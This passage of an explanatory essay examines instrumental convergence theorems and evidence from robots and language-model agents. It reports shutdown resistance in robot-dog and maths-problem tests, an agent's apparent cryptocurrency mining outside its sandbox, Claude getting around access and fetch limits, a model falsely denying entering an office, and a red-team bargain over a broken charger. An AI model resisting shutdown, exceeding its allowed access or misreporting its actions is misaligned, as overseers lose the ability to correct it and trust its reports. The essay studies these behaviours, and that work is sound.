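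By the same count, the robot is no more likely to settle in any one room than to shut down. Turner and colleagues make a similar point about a robot idling in one spot. Shutdown differs from the rooms only because the robot can't go anywhere else afterwards.

They also define the power an agent has in a state s:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here γ is the discount factor, V\*(s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now. The average is over possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change where it already is, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

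If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shut-down robot has a power of 1/2, the average value of one such number. A robot that can still choose between three rooms has a power of 3/4, the average value of the highest of three such numbers.

An action that leads to more power isn't always the better one. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another leads to a state with a power of 2/3. The first action is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because for the rest it is a detour.

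### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies to an agent that follows the best possible policy in a world with a finite number of states, all of which it can observe. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman trained systems rarely behave optimally in complicated environments, but expect their main conclusions to carry over. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) extended the work to trained agents.

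The results also depend on how the agent discounts future rewards. One result holds for any discount factor, but only if the options that follow one action match some or all of the options that follow the other. The result about shutdown needs less symmetry, but it assumes that the agent maximises its average reward per step over an unlimited future, so rewards received on the way to an end state do not affect that average.

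Suppose shutdown gives a reward of 0.8 per step from the next step onwards. The best room gives 1 per step, but the robot needs three extra steps to reach it and receives nothing on the way. Staying on is better only if γ³ is greater than 0.8, so the discount factor γ must be above about 0.93. An agent that maximises its average reward would always stay on, because those three steps don't affect the long-run average.

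None of this proves that agents will gather resources. Turner and colleagues prove a result about keeping options open, and only conjecture that, when the discount factor is close to 1, optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

The assumption about rewards has attracted the most criticism. A designer can make the robot shut down by giving shutdown the highest reward. The other 18 orders matter only if training could easily have produced one of them by mistake. Thorstad gives the analogy of someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a robber, but that doesn't mean this person could easily have become one.

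Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to choose good rewards and that some orders are more likely than others. Mistakes in training aren't random swaps, so three in four is a poor estimate of how often a real system would resist shutdown, but that doesn't mean the true figure is low.

Thorstad's other objection is to how the theorem counts states. Designers could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland had five states, the robot in the illustration would have eight possible end states, and entering Dreamland would be optimal five times in eight. Designers could then solve the problem by making shutdown more varied.

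A sensible agent would presumably notice that these states are much alike and value them about equally, so the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent would do. This objection seems right, but it weakens the argument about shutdown more than the argument about resources, because extra energy or money lets an agent bring about outcomes that differ in ways that matter for many goals.

### Taking from a region the agent doesn't care about

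Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model resources directly. They divide the universe into regions. At each step, the agent allocates its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. The resources allocated to a region determine what the agent can do there, and its actions may consume or produce resources. The agent scores each region's final state and follows the plan with the highest total.

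A resource here is anything that makes more actions available, including technology. Extra resources can add to the plans an agent is able to carry out, and they never rule any out. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a way of getting resources a "cheap lunch" if it replaces the resources it uses, as solar panels eventually generate the energy needed to make them.

Suppose the agent is indifferent to what happens in region H. Let u be the best score it can get elsewhere without H's resources, and U the score it can get elsewhere with the help of a cheap lunch in H. If U is greater than u, every optimal plan takes something from H. If the agent does care about H, the same conclusion holds as long as

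U > u + Δ

where Δ is the most that changes in H could add to or subtract from the agent's score.

The paper's example is a universe made of bits. An agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and releases one unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip a bit between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent wants as many 1s as possible in region G, which starts with four 0s. Region H has four 1s, and the agent doesn't care about them.

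The agent burns all four bits in H because that lets it flip every bit in G and score 4. Using only G, it would have to burn two bits to flip the other two, and would score 2.

Now suppose the agent values each 1 in H at w. Stripping H still scores 4, but leaving H alone scores 2 + 4w. The agent therefore strips H if w is below 0.5, even if it cares a little about the region.

Even an agent that values H highly may not leave it as the people there would like. If they wanted some of their bits to be 0s, the agent would burn or flip nearly all of those bits, because it values only 1s.

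Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer two objections. One is that an advanced AI would leave people alone because there are far more resources elsewhere in the universe. But an agent that can take resources from both places will do so unless taking Earth's uses up more resources than it gains. They doubt it would, since each square metre of land gets roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, or almost 3 kWh.

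The other objection is that intelligent agents would prefer to trade. In the model, an agent does trade, but only while trading gets it more than taking resources would. It stops trading if it becomes too powerful for people to resist and has no preference about what happens to them.

These conclusions depend on a very idealised agent. It is nearly omniscient, and it stands outside the universe it acts on, so the model can represent its destruction only crudely. It also scores only the final state, so delays don't lower its score. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say their results may have little bearing on the plans a limited algorithm would find. They suggest that designers could avoid building powerful maximisers, or choose goals that give the right incentives in places where people live.

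### Gallow's objection

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow doubts that something is rational to pursue just because it would be useful. Being a billionaire would help Gallow in many ways, but Gallow is unlikely to try to become one because trying would take too much time and might fail. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources first, since this would delay the milk.

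These examples show only that convergence isn't universal. To find out whether it is likely, Gallow treats the strength of the agent's desire for each possible outcome as random and independent of its other desires. The average strength is the same for every outcome, and a desire is as likely to be above this average as below it by the same amount.

In a single choice between two actions, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either, even if only one of them gathers resources. In a choice between three actions whose outcomes don't overlap, the agent has at least a 25 per cent chance of picking each one.

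Random desires do favour some kinds of action over others. One is a bias towards actions that leave less to chance. If the agent's likings follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected value of an action has a standard deviation of

σ × √(p₁² + p₂² + ...)

where the p's are the probabilities of its possible outcomes. This equals σ for an action with a certain outcome and about 0.71σ for a coin toss between two outcomes. The value of the certain action is therefore more likely to be very high or very low, and an action with a very high value is likely to be the best of several. But Gallow sees no reason to think that gathering resources leaves less to chance than the alternatives.

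Gallow also finds a bias towards actions that allow more choices later. Suppose an agent is offered a different prize on each of four days and can take only one. The first prize is its favourite one time in four, so it waits three times in four. The arithmetic is the same as in the shutdown illustration, so Gallow and Turner mostly agree about what happens when one option leads to more choices.

They differ more on what this implies. Gallow points out that a bias towards more choices isn't a bias towards survival. Suppose an agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Roulette leads to more possible choices, so an agent with random desires is more likely to choose it, even though each round has a one-in-six chance of killing the agent. Getting rid of people might also leave an agent with fewer choices, because people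 often force it to make decisions.

The remaining bias is towards keeping the same desires, which Gallow considers the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even this, arguing that pursuing a goal rationally doesn't require an agent to preserve it.

Gallow is right that random desires alone don't make resource-seeking likely in every decision. But resources are attractive mostly because they improve the agent's position for later decisions, which a model of a single choice between two actions leaves out. With later decisions included, Gallow's own result favours gathering resources whenever doing so adds choices and has no downside. How often that happens depends on the world and on the agent's desires, and can't be determined by sampling desires at random.

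### Replies to Gallow and newer criticisms

Tarsney partly answers Gallow and Thorstad. Tarsney's framework describes a position by the probabilities the agent can give to the possible outcomes. One position gives more power than another if it lets the agent do everything the other does and more. An agent with random goals is then more likely to choose the position that gives more power.

The result is stronger if the better position gives the agent more control over every possible outcome. Suppose an agent faces three equally likely outcomes, and extra energy would let it raise the chance of any one of them from a third to a half. Whichever outcome it prefers, it will want the energy, and it will give something up or take some risk to get it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power can give this kind of control. He admits that this is an idealisation, since most real choices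 close off some possibilities while opening others.

When neither position includes everything the other offers, it may be impossible to say which one most agents would choose. Tarsney proves this with an example. In the four-outcome version, an agent in position X can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three with a one-third chance each. In position Y, it can raise the chance of one outcome to a half, leaving the other three with a one-sixth chance each.

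An agent that is happy with anything except one disaster should choose X, because there it can rule out the disaster, while Y would leave a one-sixth chance of it. An agent that cares about only one outcome should choose Y, where it gets that outcome half the time instead of a third of the time. So even a perfectly rational agent's choice can be unpredictable to someone who knows nothing about its goals.

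Tarsney concludes that the thesis is most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining near-total control, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with that much control. It is less informative about agents in a world like the present one, where many others hold power and seeking more of it is risky.

An agent can also seek power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines a group ordering pizza. Everyone would go along with any suggestion, so each person has complete power over the toppings. Conflict arises when people want different things and won't defer to one another.

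An agent might also dislike power-seeking itself, a possibility Tarsney's model leaves out. Tarsney suggests that if nothing is known about the agent, such a dislike is no more likely than a liking for power, so agents might still tend to seek power overall. However, designers do know something about their systems and can train them to have this dislike, though the training may not work.

Other critics question the assumption that an agent has one overriding goal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that evolved agents such as humans have no single utility function, or scale on which they rank every outcome. This is a good reason not to treat every intelligent system as a paperclip maximiser, Bostrom's imaginary AI that turns everything it can into paperclips. But an agent with several goals may still find money useful for most of them, as people do.

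*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and casts doubt on whether existing accounts support the conclusion that capable agents would be dangerous. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, cites the convergence literature only as supporting evidence and notes Gallow's finding that random desires don't favour survival.

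Thorstad thinks language models have already weakened the assumption that an AI would care too little about what people lose. Russell imagined a system that gives everyone tumours because this is the fastest way to test cures for cancer. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would do this if its only aim were to cure cancer quickly, and it said it would not, on moral grounds. This answer shows that the model can recognise a bad plan when someone describes it, but is much weaker evidence of what it would do if it came across such a plan while working alone.

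### When the thesis predicts more than recharging

A robot may recharge simply because its task needs energy and it has a charger. The thesis predicts more than that only if four conditions all hold.

The argument holds only if extra resources keep helping the agent achieve its goal. This condition can fail if the goal is limited, since a robot that has to deliver one coffee gains almost nothing from a tenth battery. But a limited goal may not be enough if the agent maximises its chance of success. If a spare battery raised that chance from 99 to 99.5 per cent, the agent would still seek one, provided that getting it didn't make success less likely in some other way. The condition fails more clearly if the agent stops looking for improvements once its plan is good enough. Benson-Tilsen and Soares warn that even this may not be safe, because one good enough plan is to build another powerful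 agent to do the job.

For the argument to hold, the agent must also be able to find means that nobody listed. It can't do this if its designers have given it a fixed set of actions and no combination of them gets it more resources than it was allotted. Keeping the set small may not be enough, because an agent that can only send messages might persuade someone to bring it another battery. The condition also fails if better means exist but the agent isn't capable of finding them.

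Gathering resources usually reduces reward now and increases it later, so the agent has to plan far enough ahead. Suppose it gives up 1 unit of reward today for equipment that adds 0.1 at every later step. With a discount factor of γ, the equipment is worth 0.1 × γ/(1 − γ), which exceeds 1 only if γ is above about 0.91. If the job ends after five more steps, the equipment adds at most 0.5, which is less than the agent gave up. A short job or heavy discounting can therefore make this condition false, just as heavy discounting can make it best for Wawerla and Vaughan's robot to let its battery run out.

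Finally, the downsides of taking resources have to be small compared with what the agent gains. They include effort, the risk of failure and anything the agent dislikes about the act, such as harming people. Greater intelligence doesn't necessarily reduce these downsides because, as Gallow notes, they depend on the agent's desires as well as its abilities.

Whether an agent should try to take extra resources also depends on how well it expects to do without them. Suppose it rates outcomes from 0, complete failure, to 1, complete success. It expects 0.6 if it keeps to its allowance, 0.9 if it takes more without getting caught, and 0 if it gets caught. It should try only if the chance of getting caught is below one in three. If a more generous allowance raised the 0.6 to 0.85, that chance would have to be below about 6 per cent. An operator can therefore make taking more not worth the risk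 by guarding resources better, or by giving the agent enough to do its job well.

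## When a language model manages the robot's battery

Some robots now take their orders from a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the model may also decide when to charge. A language model is closer to the general agents in the last section than a docking program is, because it can plan steps that no engineer listed. In robot tests so far, models have responded to a low battery by going to the dock or asking for help. Tests that didn't involve batteries had more worrying results, with some models resisting shutdown and some software agents going beyond the limits people had set.

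### Passing the butter

Robot makers often divide control between two AI models. One, the orchestrator, chooses the next step, and the other turns that step into movements. To test the orchestrator by itself, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in real workplaces, used a robot simple enough to need no second model (*Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025). The robot had wheels, a camera, a laser scanner and a tray, but no arms, and standard software handled its mapping and obstacle avoidance.

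At each step, the language model reasoned about the robot's situation and picked one action from a list. It could drive, turn, wait, take a photo, consult the map, go to a point on it, or exchange messages with people. For upkeep, it could also dock, undock or check the battery. The model's standing instructions set no recharge threshold, but they included putting the robot in the best position to help later if it had nothing left to do. A sensible model would take that as a reason to charge, much as the fungus-eater eats so that it can go on mining.

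The benchmark had six tasks based on a request to pass the butter. The robot had to find delivered packages, work out which one held butter, notice that a person had left their desk, wait for someone to take the butter, and plan a long route in legs of at most four metres. The sixth task was to complete the whole delivery within 15 minutes and end at the dock. Each model tried each task five times. Three people also steered the robot with the same tools, without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand.

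The table gives the share of successful trials and lists separately the two tasks in which the robot had to return to its dock at the end.

| Controller | All six tasks | Complete delivery | Waiting for pick-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95% | 100% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37% | 40% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 30% | 40% | 20% |
| Gemini ER 1.5 | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 | 23% | 40% | 0% |
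| Llama 4 Maverick | 7% | 0% | 0% |

With 30 trials per model, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.1 by a single trial. The robot started every trial with enough charge, so the scores measure how well the models ran errands and give little evidence of how well they would manage a battery. In one failure that involved the charger, Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and sent the robot back to its dock six seconds later, before anyone could confirm taking it. The user had asked the robot to return and charge after the delivery, so this looks more like a failure to wait than a preference for charging.

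All six models date from 2025, and general models have since become much better at controlling robots. According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the best system's relative capability on an index of robot benchmarks rose more than ninefold in the three months to November 2026. Language models now hold the top two places, ahead of systems designed only for robots. Williams' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra painting the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which models steer a simulated humanoid and may keep the notes and code they wrote while practising.

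These results measure skill at moving a robot, not judgement about when to charge it. But a model that controls an arm might be able to pick up a plug, whereas the models in Butter-Bench could get power only by ordering the robot to dock.

### Twenty-five attempts to dock

While Andon Labs was developing the benchmark, the robot's battery ran low and its charging dock malfunctioned. Claude Sonnet 3.5, an older Anthropic model, was controlling the robot and had been instructed to redock it. The first attempt timed out with the battery at 19 per cent. The model reported this accurately and suggested that someone check that the dock was visible and accessible. After the second attempt failed, it asked for someone to look for obstacles and check the dock's power supply.

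The model kept receiving the same instruction, and its replies eventually turned into pages of mock despair. It still listed the battery's charge, voltage and current, but it added invented system crashes, notes from a therapy session about "docking anxiety", reviews of a play about failing to dock, and a musical. By the time it wrote the musical, it was counting 25 attempts, and the battery still read 19 per cent.

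The trace that Sharrock and colleagues published doesn't show the model looking for power anywhere else. It kept trying the same dock and calling for technical support, at first sensibly and then as a joke. This is weak evidence about what a more capable robot would do, because this one had no arms and couldn't have plugged itself in. The theatrical language is also weak evidence, because a model that has learned from human writing can produce a comic monologue about a doomed robot without having a goal of staying charged. The commands the model sent are better evidence.

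The program around the model was partly at fault. A retry limit like Nav2's default would have ended the episode after four attempts and left the problem to a person.

Andon Labs couldn't reproduce the behaviour in newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt to charge, but its response was far less extreme than the older model's.

### An offer to fix the charger

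The incident gave Andon Labs the idea for another test. The team let the battery run low, made the model believe the charger was broken, and offered to fix it if the model did something it shouldn't. In the paper's example, the model had to share what was on an open laptop at an empty desk. The screen showed a document, clearly marked confidential, about staff the company was letting go.

Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture and said the screen appeared to show an email inbox. This supports the team's suggestion that the model may not have understood that the content was confidential. GPT-5 mentioned the open laptop but refused to read out or share its text. When the user offered to come and close the laptop, GPT-5 gave its location. Sharrock and colleagues treat both responses as security weaknesses, but GPT-5's is harder to fault because the user had given a good reason for asking.

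The paper reports no comparison run with a full battery and a working charger, so the test can't show that low charge caused either disclosure. The models might have answered a colleague's question the same way at any battery level. The printed exchanges don't mention the bargain, and GPT-5 ended its message by saying it would wait two minutes and then go to the dock to recharge. That would be an odd plan for a model that was disclosing information because it believed its charger didn't work.

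A better test would vary the battery level and the offer separately, with more than a few runs of each version. Suppose a model disclosed the information in all five runs with a low battery and in two of five with a full one. If the battery made no difference and seven of the ten runs were going to end in disclosure anyway, chance alone would still produce this large difference one time in 12.

### A farm robot with one place to charge

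In *Agentic AI for Robot Control*, Lima, Vinci and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's o3 model to plan for Valdemar, a crop-monitoring robot, in simulation. The model's instructions described a shelter with a charging station. Other software read the battery and reported its level as "okay", "low" or "critical", using thresholds that the engineers had set. The model then chose how the robot should respond.

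The team asked the robot to scan three places and adjusted the simulation so that the battery ran low on the way. In repeated trials, the model interrupted the job, drove the robot back to the shelter and docked it to charge. It then resumed the route, finished the scans and returned the robot to the shelter. The robot vacuum at the start of this report follows much the same sequence, but engineers wrote that sequence in advance.

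The model was less consistent about when to stop charging. Nobody had given it a target, and in different runs it chose 80, 90 or 100 per cent. For a robot with its own charger, this hardly matters. In a warehouse where a full charge takes half an hour, charging to 100 per cent instead of 80 would occupy a shared charger for another six minutes. An operator can solve the problem by stating a target.

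A more serious weakness was that the model could react to a low battery only between actions. If the battery became low just after the robot had set off, the robot might keep driving away from the shelter until it reached its destination. For example, suppose that "low" means below 20 per cent for the earlier corridor robot, which uses 0.1 per cent of its battery per metre. The robot is 50 metres from its charger with 21 per cent left when the model sends it 120 metres further out. The battery becomes low after about 10 metres, but the model cannot react until the robot arrives, 170 metres from the charger with 9 per cent left. On the way back, the robot stops 80 metres short. With a distance-based threshold, the robot would have charged before leaving, because the whole trip needs 29 per cent.

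The test also showed that restricting the model's actions worked better than writing rules into its instructions. The model could affect the robot only through a fixed list of actions, and Lima and colleagues credit that list with keeping the robot's behaviour safe when users asked for impossible things. The team often had to repeat a safety rule in several places in the instructions, and the model still occasionally broke some rules during long jobs. A designer who wants a robot to use only one charger should therefore leave other chargers off the action list rather than rely on an instruction to avoid them.

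In another experiment, using a physical robot with an arm, the model chose a movement that would have driven the arm into a table. The user pressed the emergency stop. The model detected that the arm could no longer move and sent no more commands until the user released the stop. This was the right response, but the user's safety didn't depend on it, because the arm couldn't have moved even if the model had sent a command.

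### Shutting down a model before it has finished

Other researchers have tested cases where the model's cooperation does matter. In February 2026, Palisade Research's *Technical Report* described a language model that was using a robot dog to patrol a room. After seeing a person press the off button, the model acted to prevent its shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 software trials on 13 models, several of which sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to complete a simple task.

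The robot dog's stop button took effect only at the robot's next action, which gave the model a chance to respond. An industrial emergency stop works through a separate circuit, so software can't respond before it takes effect. The trials give engineers good reason to keep that circuit out of the model's reach, but they don't show that a model can defeat one.

Researchers disagree about why the models resisted. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributes the resistance to unclear instructions. The team used a version of an earlier Palisade test in which a model works through maths problems and learns partway that asking for the next one will shut it down. The model then has two instructions and can't follow both. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately in 1,000 runs of each version.

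| What the model was told | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| Allow a shutdown if one comes | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shut down after finishing the problems | 100% |

The first figure makes the model look worse than it was, because the team counted any other action as a failure to comply, including an attempt to hand in its answers early. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied every time in at least 500 runs each when the instructions were clear. A thousand runs without a failure suggest a true failure rate below about 0.3 per cent, though only for this test and wording.

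Clear wording also helped with the robot dog. Palisade Research reports that resistance fell from 52 to 2 in 100 simulated trials when the instructions explicitly told the model to allow shutdown. But Schlatter and colleagues found that some models interfered in up to 97 per cent of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. The models were also less likely to obey that instruction when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions where developers would normally put it. When Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified instructions in its own test, they worked less well than the ones DeepMind had written. So an instruction can be very effective or almost useless, depending on the model and the wording, and developers have to test each combination.

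Google DeepMind concludes that the results point to accidents caused by ambiguity, not strong evidence of a drive to survive. It also warns that resistance could return in a modified test. Many of the models' recorded thoughts suggest doubt that the situation was real. In 33 per cent of the runs where Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't comply, its thoughts raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. Among such runs where it had received a warning, the figure was 89 per cent.

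In reply to the analysis, one reader argued that a model that avoids shutdown to finish its task is doing exactly what the thesis of instrumental convergence predicts. On this view, a clear instruction outweighs that reasoning without removing it. Another reader accepted that the model had a reason to stay on for this task but saw no evidence of a more general tendency to preserve itself.

The first reply seems right about what the experiment can rule out. The results are evidence against the model valuing survival for its own sake, but neither the fungus-eater nor Russell's coffee robot values survival that way. The last row of the table fits the same pattern. The model complied with shutdown once it had finished the problems and shutdown could no longer interrupt them, just as Wawerla and Vaughan's robot has no reason to charge when no reward is left to earn. The second reply is a fair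 warning against reading more into the case, since having a reason to finish a few maths problems is very different from having a plan to gather resources.

### Software agents that go outside their limits

A robot has to reach a resource physically, whereas a software agent may need only a network connection. There is some evidence of agents using one to get resources that nobody had offered them. For example, *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper on the training of a programming agent called ROME, reports that a firewall flagged activity from the training servers, including traffic consistent with cryptocurrency mining. Nobody had asked for this activity, and it went outside the agent's sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

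Mining turns computing power into money, so it would count as resource-seeking by a means that nobody had listed. But the firewall's alerts are indirect evidence of mining, and they don't show what the money would have been for. Cryptocurrency also seems unlikely to have helped with a programming exercise. Training may instead have led the agent to try many kinds of commands, some of which happened to be harmful. That would still be a security problem, but it would support the thesis less.

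Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes smaller cases. In some, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and in others it got around limits on its web-fetching tool. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world effects.

These cases fit the thesis better than the mining does, because a model that needs data for its job has an obvious reason to get it. They also differ from the docking incident. Claude Sonnet 3.5 could charge only at one dock, but a model with web access has many routes to the same data, so designers who block one may simply lead it to another.

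### When the model is also the safety system

Some developers now expect the language model to enforce safety rules as well as follow them. In its model card for Gemini Robotics ER 2, published on 30 July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) reports significant gains in following safety instructions and monitoring people's safety. The model is a later version of one of the models in Butter-Bench. It performs about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general model, on rules against harmful content.

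Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* adds that the model stops a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and lets it resume only when the area is clear. The model did better than its predecessor, ER 1.6, and other leading models on tests of obeying physical limits and detecting people. Google is also introducing a benchmark that tests whether a model enforces safety constraints, judges what is physically feasible and asks people for clarification when it needs to.

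A protective stop does the same job on a driverless truck, but the standard for those trucks requires a rate below one dangerous failure per million hours. A benchmark that scores a model on a set of test cases can't establish a rate that low, so a stop triggered by the model would be useful in addition to a laser scanner but not as a replacement for it.

Good behaviour in conversation is an even less reliable guide to how a model will control a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent Claude models on six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when the situations were described in text, but when they had to steer a simulated robot through the same situations, they often misunderstood their surroundings and did much worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers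 designed the situations to expose failures, so these figures don't indicate how often such things would happen in a real home.

In 62 of 100 simulations in the same study, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had. Operators of simpler robots can usually trust a fault code or a reported position, because the software that produces it can't make up a different answer. When a language model is in charge, operators should check the navigation software's log to find out where the robot has been or which charger it used.

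## Whether bounded robots are evidence about general agents

Robots that charge at their own docks and stop when someone presses a button are weak evidence about general agents, because they would do so whether or not the thesis of convergent resource acquisition is true. Several well-known sceptics of AI risk are still reassured by the record of ordinary engineering, and part of their argument is sound. The methods engineers use to limit robots also have counterparts in software, although a capable agent could get around them in ways a warehouse robot cannot.

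### What would count as evidence

An observation favours one hypothesis over another only if it is likelier under the first. Bayes' theorem turns this into a rule for updating odds:

new odds on the thesis = old odds × (chance of the observation if the thesis is true ÷ chance if it is false)

Suppose a robot vacuum has a 98 per cent chance of staying within its bounds if the thesis holds for general agents, and a 99 per cent chance if it doesn't. Someone who gave the thesis a 50 per cent chance should lower that to 49.7 per cent after watching the vacuum return to its dock.

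Suppose instead that an agent with open-ended means, such as a program that runs a small business with a bank account and internet access, has a 0.5 chance of staying within its limits if the thesis is true and a 0.95 chance if it is false. If we start with a 50 per cent probability that the thesis is true, seeing the agent stay within its limits would lower that to 34 per cent. Seeing it exceed them would be stronger evidence, because that is ten times as likely if the thesis is true (0.5 against 0.05), and would raise the probability from 50 to 91 per cent.

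These figures are guesses, but the two for the vacuum should be close together because it has no way to take a second battery, regardless of what is true of more capable machines.

Millions of robot vacuums are not much better evidence than one, because they all stay within their bounds for the same reasons, such as having no arms and only one dock. Someone who knows those reasons learns almost nothing from a second vacuum. By contrast, a hundred independent tests, each as weak as one vacuum, would together cut the odds on the thesis by nearly two thirds.

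Evidence for the thesis has to pass the same test. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has told a story about a chatbot that planned to copy itself to a new server, and concluded that such systems want to survive as people do. The story is weak evidence for that conclusion, because a model that was merely following instructions might do the same. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) reports that the chatbot had instructions to pursue its goal at all costs, and that the scenario spelled out how it might copy itself. When the magazine's writer asked Hinton about this, he instead gave the familiar argument that a sufficiently intelligent agent will realise it has to survive to achieve its goals.

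### The sceptics' appeal to engineering

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argue that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. They say animals have a survival instinct because they evolved by natural selection, and that AI systems, which did not, can be intelligent without one. They add that the drive to dominate varies even among intelligent animals. Orangutans, for example, live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance.

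Robots support part of this argument, because designers decide how much a robot values its own upkeep. Wawerla and Vaughan's robot values energy only for the work it makes possible. At the other extreme, *Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots* (2023) describes a robot whose goal was its own upkeep. It was rewarded for keeping its energy in balance, so it had no use for a surplus. When its battery drained quickly, it learned to stay inside the fastest charging station. When the battery drained slowly, it spent more time at the slowest station, where it was less likely to take in too much energy.

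But the thesis doesn't depend on an instinct, so showing that machines have no inherited drives leaves it standing.

The psychologist Steven Pinker relies more directly on how engineers work. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) finds it bizarre to think that roboticists won't build in safeguards, since the makers of table saws and cars did so with ordinary common sense. He also considers a machine so good at "commandeering energy" that it endangers people. He replies that this could happen only if AI arrived faster than people could design precautions, and that in reality there will be "humans wielding the screwdriver at every stage".

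In *We're told to fear robots*, a 2018 Popular Science article, Pinker adds that engineers develop AI in small steps, test it before use and keep adjusting it. He also notes that none of the programs of the time had made a move towards taking over the lab.

Much of the history of docking robots fits this description. Open-RMF's maintainers, for instance, learned from a user that busy robots might not reach their chargers, and changed the software. The fix took 14 months, which was tolerable because the worst likely result was a stranded robot. The same delay would be much more serious with an agent that could use the time to evade the fix.

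Pinker's argument also assumed slow progress, an assumption that has held up poorly. In 2018 he described each AI system as an "idiot savant" that could hardly handle problems it wasn't set up to solve. General language models now do better on robot benchmarks than systems designed only for robots. Engineers can still test and adjust these models, but they have less time between generations and more kinds of behaviour to test.

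### Drexler's bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that even very intelligent systems might have no use for extra resources. He starts from Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis, which allows a highly intelligent system to have a goal limited in scope and time. A translation program's only goal, for example, is to translate the sentence it is given. Seeking resources for the long term would waste effort, so developers who train it for efficiency would tend to remove such behaviour, along with any planning that isn't part of the job.

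Drexler expects advanced AI to consist mostly of many such services, including services that develop other services. Warehouse fleets already look something like this. In Open-RMF, one program announces jobs, another bids for them, and a third reserves chargers. None needs a goal beyond its own part of the work.

Resource-seeking can still appear in the system as a whole. Drexler calls this a "tropism", the word for a plant's growth towards light. Self-driving cars avoid destroying themselves, and AI services acquire resources by doing work worth paying for, or sometimes by theft or fraud. No single component has to plan any of this. For example, no car chose the sites where Waymo charges its cars in Santa Monica.

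The whole system can therefore exceed its bounds even when every component stays within its own, but in Waymo's case people and courts could see who was responsible. That would be harder if software chose the sites, negotiated the leases and paid for them.

Drexler's argument is strongest for short tasks with a clear end and weaker for months-long jobs, such as running a business or managing a research project, where extra money or computing power keeps being useful. Developers can split these jobs into bounded services, but customers may prefer to give one agent the whole job. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 Years*, a later retrospective that covers language models, still presents general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. That is one way to build general AI, and it is reassuring only to the extent that developers use it.

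### Recharging that nobody rewarded

The case for worry begins with robots that learned to recharge although their reward didn't include recharging. In the clearest early example, *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot* (1996), Floreano and Mondada put a robot 55 millimetres wide in a small arena with a lamp in one corner. A black patch of floor below the lamp instantly refilled the robot's simulated battery.

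A computer generated a population of small neural networks, tried each one on the robot, and bred new networks from those that scored best. The score at each step was

score = V × (1 − i)

where V is the average speed of the wheels and i is the reading of the proximity sensor closest to an obstacle. The robot earned nothing while it was on the black patch. A full battery lasted 50 steps, and each trial ended after 150 at most, so a robot that never recharged could work for only a third of the available time.

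After 240 generations, which took ten days, the best robot returned to the charging patch with about 10 per cent of its charge left, enough for less than two seconds. It then turned round and left at once. When Floreano and Mondada placed it near the patch, it avoided the patch if its battery was full and drove straight there if the battery was nearly empty.

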